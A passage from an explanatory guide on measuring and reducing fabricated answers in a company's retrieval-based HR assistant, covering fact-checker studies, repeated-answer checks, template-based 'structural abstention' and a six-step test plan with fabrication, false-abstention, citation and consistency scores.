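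*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a summary written by ChatGPT and published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives more detail, but its figures need checking against RAND's full report. It puts accuracy at 48% for ordinary RAG, 53% for a model with a long context and 54% for GraphRAG, which searches a network of the people, things and ideas in the documents. With only 240 claims, the differences between the systems could be due to chance. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 80% when the categories were reduced to true and false.

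In one example from the summary, the claim was that several signs of stress among teachers had all increased by a statistically significant amount. One had not, but GraphRAG labelled the claim true. This kind of error is hard for a checker to catch because nearly every word of the claim has support.

If Marlow's checker correctly judged 80% of right drafts and 80% of wrong ones, it would show 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Selective accuracy would be 97.3%, almost the same as in the first example, but coverage would fall to 74%. The policy claims were probably harder than questions about leave, and RAND tested basic systems, so a good checker in December 2026 may do considerably better.

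Giving a checker its own search has a drawback. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) tested claims against two collections of Wikipedia text, one selected by annotators and the other complete. The table combines the results for two sets of claims.

| Kind of claim | Correct with selected text | Correct with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |
| Not enough information | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

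The larger collection made no difference overall when there was evidence to find. When there was none, the checker usually gave a verdict anyway, perhaps because a large collection nearly always contains something related. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, if the full collection held evidence that the annotators had missed. Still, a checker that seldom reports a lack of evidence is poor at catching invented answers.

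The quality of the evidence matters as well as the amount. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. Marlow could do the equivalent by letting the checker search only the current handbook and other documents the personnel department has approved.

### Comparing repeated answers

A simpler check is to ask the assistant the same question two or more times and show the answer only if the replies agree. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, asking GPT-5 twice removed 30 wrong answers for every seven right ones. That makes the check worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers for every ten right ones, so a wrong answer would have to do at least about half as much harm as a right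 answer does good.

To check an answer, an assistant that searches documents should reword the question and repeat the whole process, including the search, because two answers based on the same passages are likely to contain the same mistake. Repeating the process at least doubles the cost and may slow the reply.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are correct when its errors are systematic. Leung and colleagues had their software classify each error ten times. At least eight of the ten votes agreed for 76% of the errors, yet the most common label usually differed from the one people chose. Repeating a question can therefore show whether a model's answers are consistent, but it does not show whether the model has misinterpreted the task.

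### Values that only code may supply

For some questions, a company can keep the model from producing the answer itself. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, proposes letting a model influence which question a system answers but never the value it returns. Wu draws on a system for sales staff that he led at Apple between 2021 and 2024.

Suppose a Marlow employee asks, "How much holiday have I got left?"

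1. A model works out the likely meaning and fills in details such as the type of leave and the year.
2. Ordinary code matches the result to a list of questions that staff have written in advance.
3. The assistant asks, "Do you want to know how many days of annual leave you have left in 2026?"
4. If the employee agrees, code runs a fixed query on the personnel database.
5. Software puts the number into a sentence.

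If no question on the list matches, the assistant declines and suggests the nearest questions it can answer. Wu calls this structural abstention. The system can't produce an answer outside its list, so this method, unlike a cut-off, doesn't depend on an estimate of confidence.

The method can also catch questions that sound clear but aren't. Some shops in the sales system belonged to two categories. When a user asked for total sales across both, adding the two categories' figures would have counted those shops twice, so the system asked the user to choose one category. A model writing its own query might have returned a believable total with no sign of the problem.

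This method limits which questions the system can answer. People had to write a few thousand question templates for Apple's system. A mistake in a template produces the same wrong answer every time, and users may approve the confirmation without reading it. Wu advises against the method when users can inspect the query themselves, when most questions are new, or when a refusal is worse than an error.

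Wu publishes no accuracy figures and acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim that users are better off with visible refusals than with fluent but wrong answers. Apple's team eventually moved to a more flexible system in which a model wrote the queries, but the database still did the arithmetic. The method therefore works better for balances, prices and stock levels than for the prose in a handbook. To use it for adoption leave, Marlow would first have to put its leave entitlements in a table.

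### A test plan for a deployed assistant

A company can't choose among these remedies from published results alone, because its documents and questions differ from those in the studies. Testing the model by itself isn't enough either. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026), from the United Nations' computing centre (UNICC), makes this point about an assistant for World Bank documents, whose behaviour also depended on its search and safeguards. Marlow should test the assistant that employees use, with the same files and permissions.

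A reasonable plan would have six steps:

1. Collect 100 questions that the files answer, preferably from real employees. Record the right answer and the passage that supports it. Include questions that need several passages, a table or a calculation, as Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) do in *LIT-RAGBench*.
2. Write 50 questions on similar subjects that the files don't answer. Search the files by hand to make sure.
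3. Reword every question twice, at least once without the handbook's own terms.
4. Ask all 450 versions once a week for five weeks, each in a new conversation, and again after any update.
5. Save every answer with its citations, the passages the model received and the version of the model.
6. Have people grade a sample. If a model grades the rest, compare its grades with theirs.

The unanswerable questions need the most care. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) used questions with no supporting passage in the collection. Searches that followed links between related subjects returned plausible but unsupported text for these questions more often than keyword or combined searches did. Marlow could also delete section 7.3 from a test copy of its files and ask about adoption leave in both versions, provided no other file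 repeats the figure.

The results should include at least four separate scores:

| Score | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Replies that contain a false or baseless statement | All replies, with answerable and unanswerable questions listed separately |
| False abstention | Replies that decline or report the information missing | Replies to answerable questions |
| Citation support | Claims that their cited source supports | Claims that need a source |
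| Consistency | Questions that get materially the same answer every time | All questions |

A single score can hide important differences. Here are invented results for two versions of Marlow's assistant, each asked the 150 original questions once.

| Result | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Handled correctly overall | 120 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Fabricated, answerable questions | 4 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
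| Fabricated, unanswerable questions | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| False abstentions | 6 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Both versions score 80%, but X often guesses and Y often returns no answer. Marlow might first trace a few failures to confirm the cause, then improve the instructions for X and the search for Y.

Chance can strongly affect the results of small tests. If an assistant fabricated nothing on 50 unanswerable questions, its true fabrication rate on similar questions could still be almost 6%. Asking the same 50 questions every week would show whether the answers change, but only new questions can narrow that estimate. Marlow should also keep some questions away from the people who adjust the system, so that they can't tune it to those questions.

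Someone has to rerun the full set of test questions after each repair. When the handbook changes, someone also has to update the answer key, or the test will mark the new correct answer as wrong.
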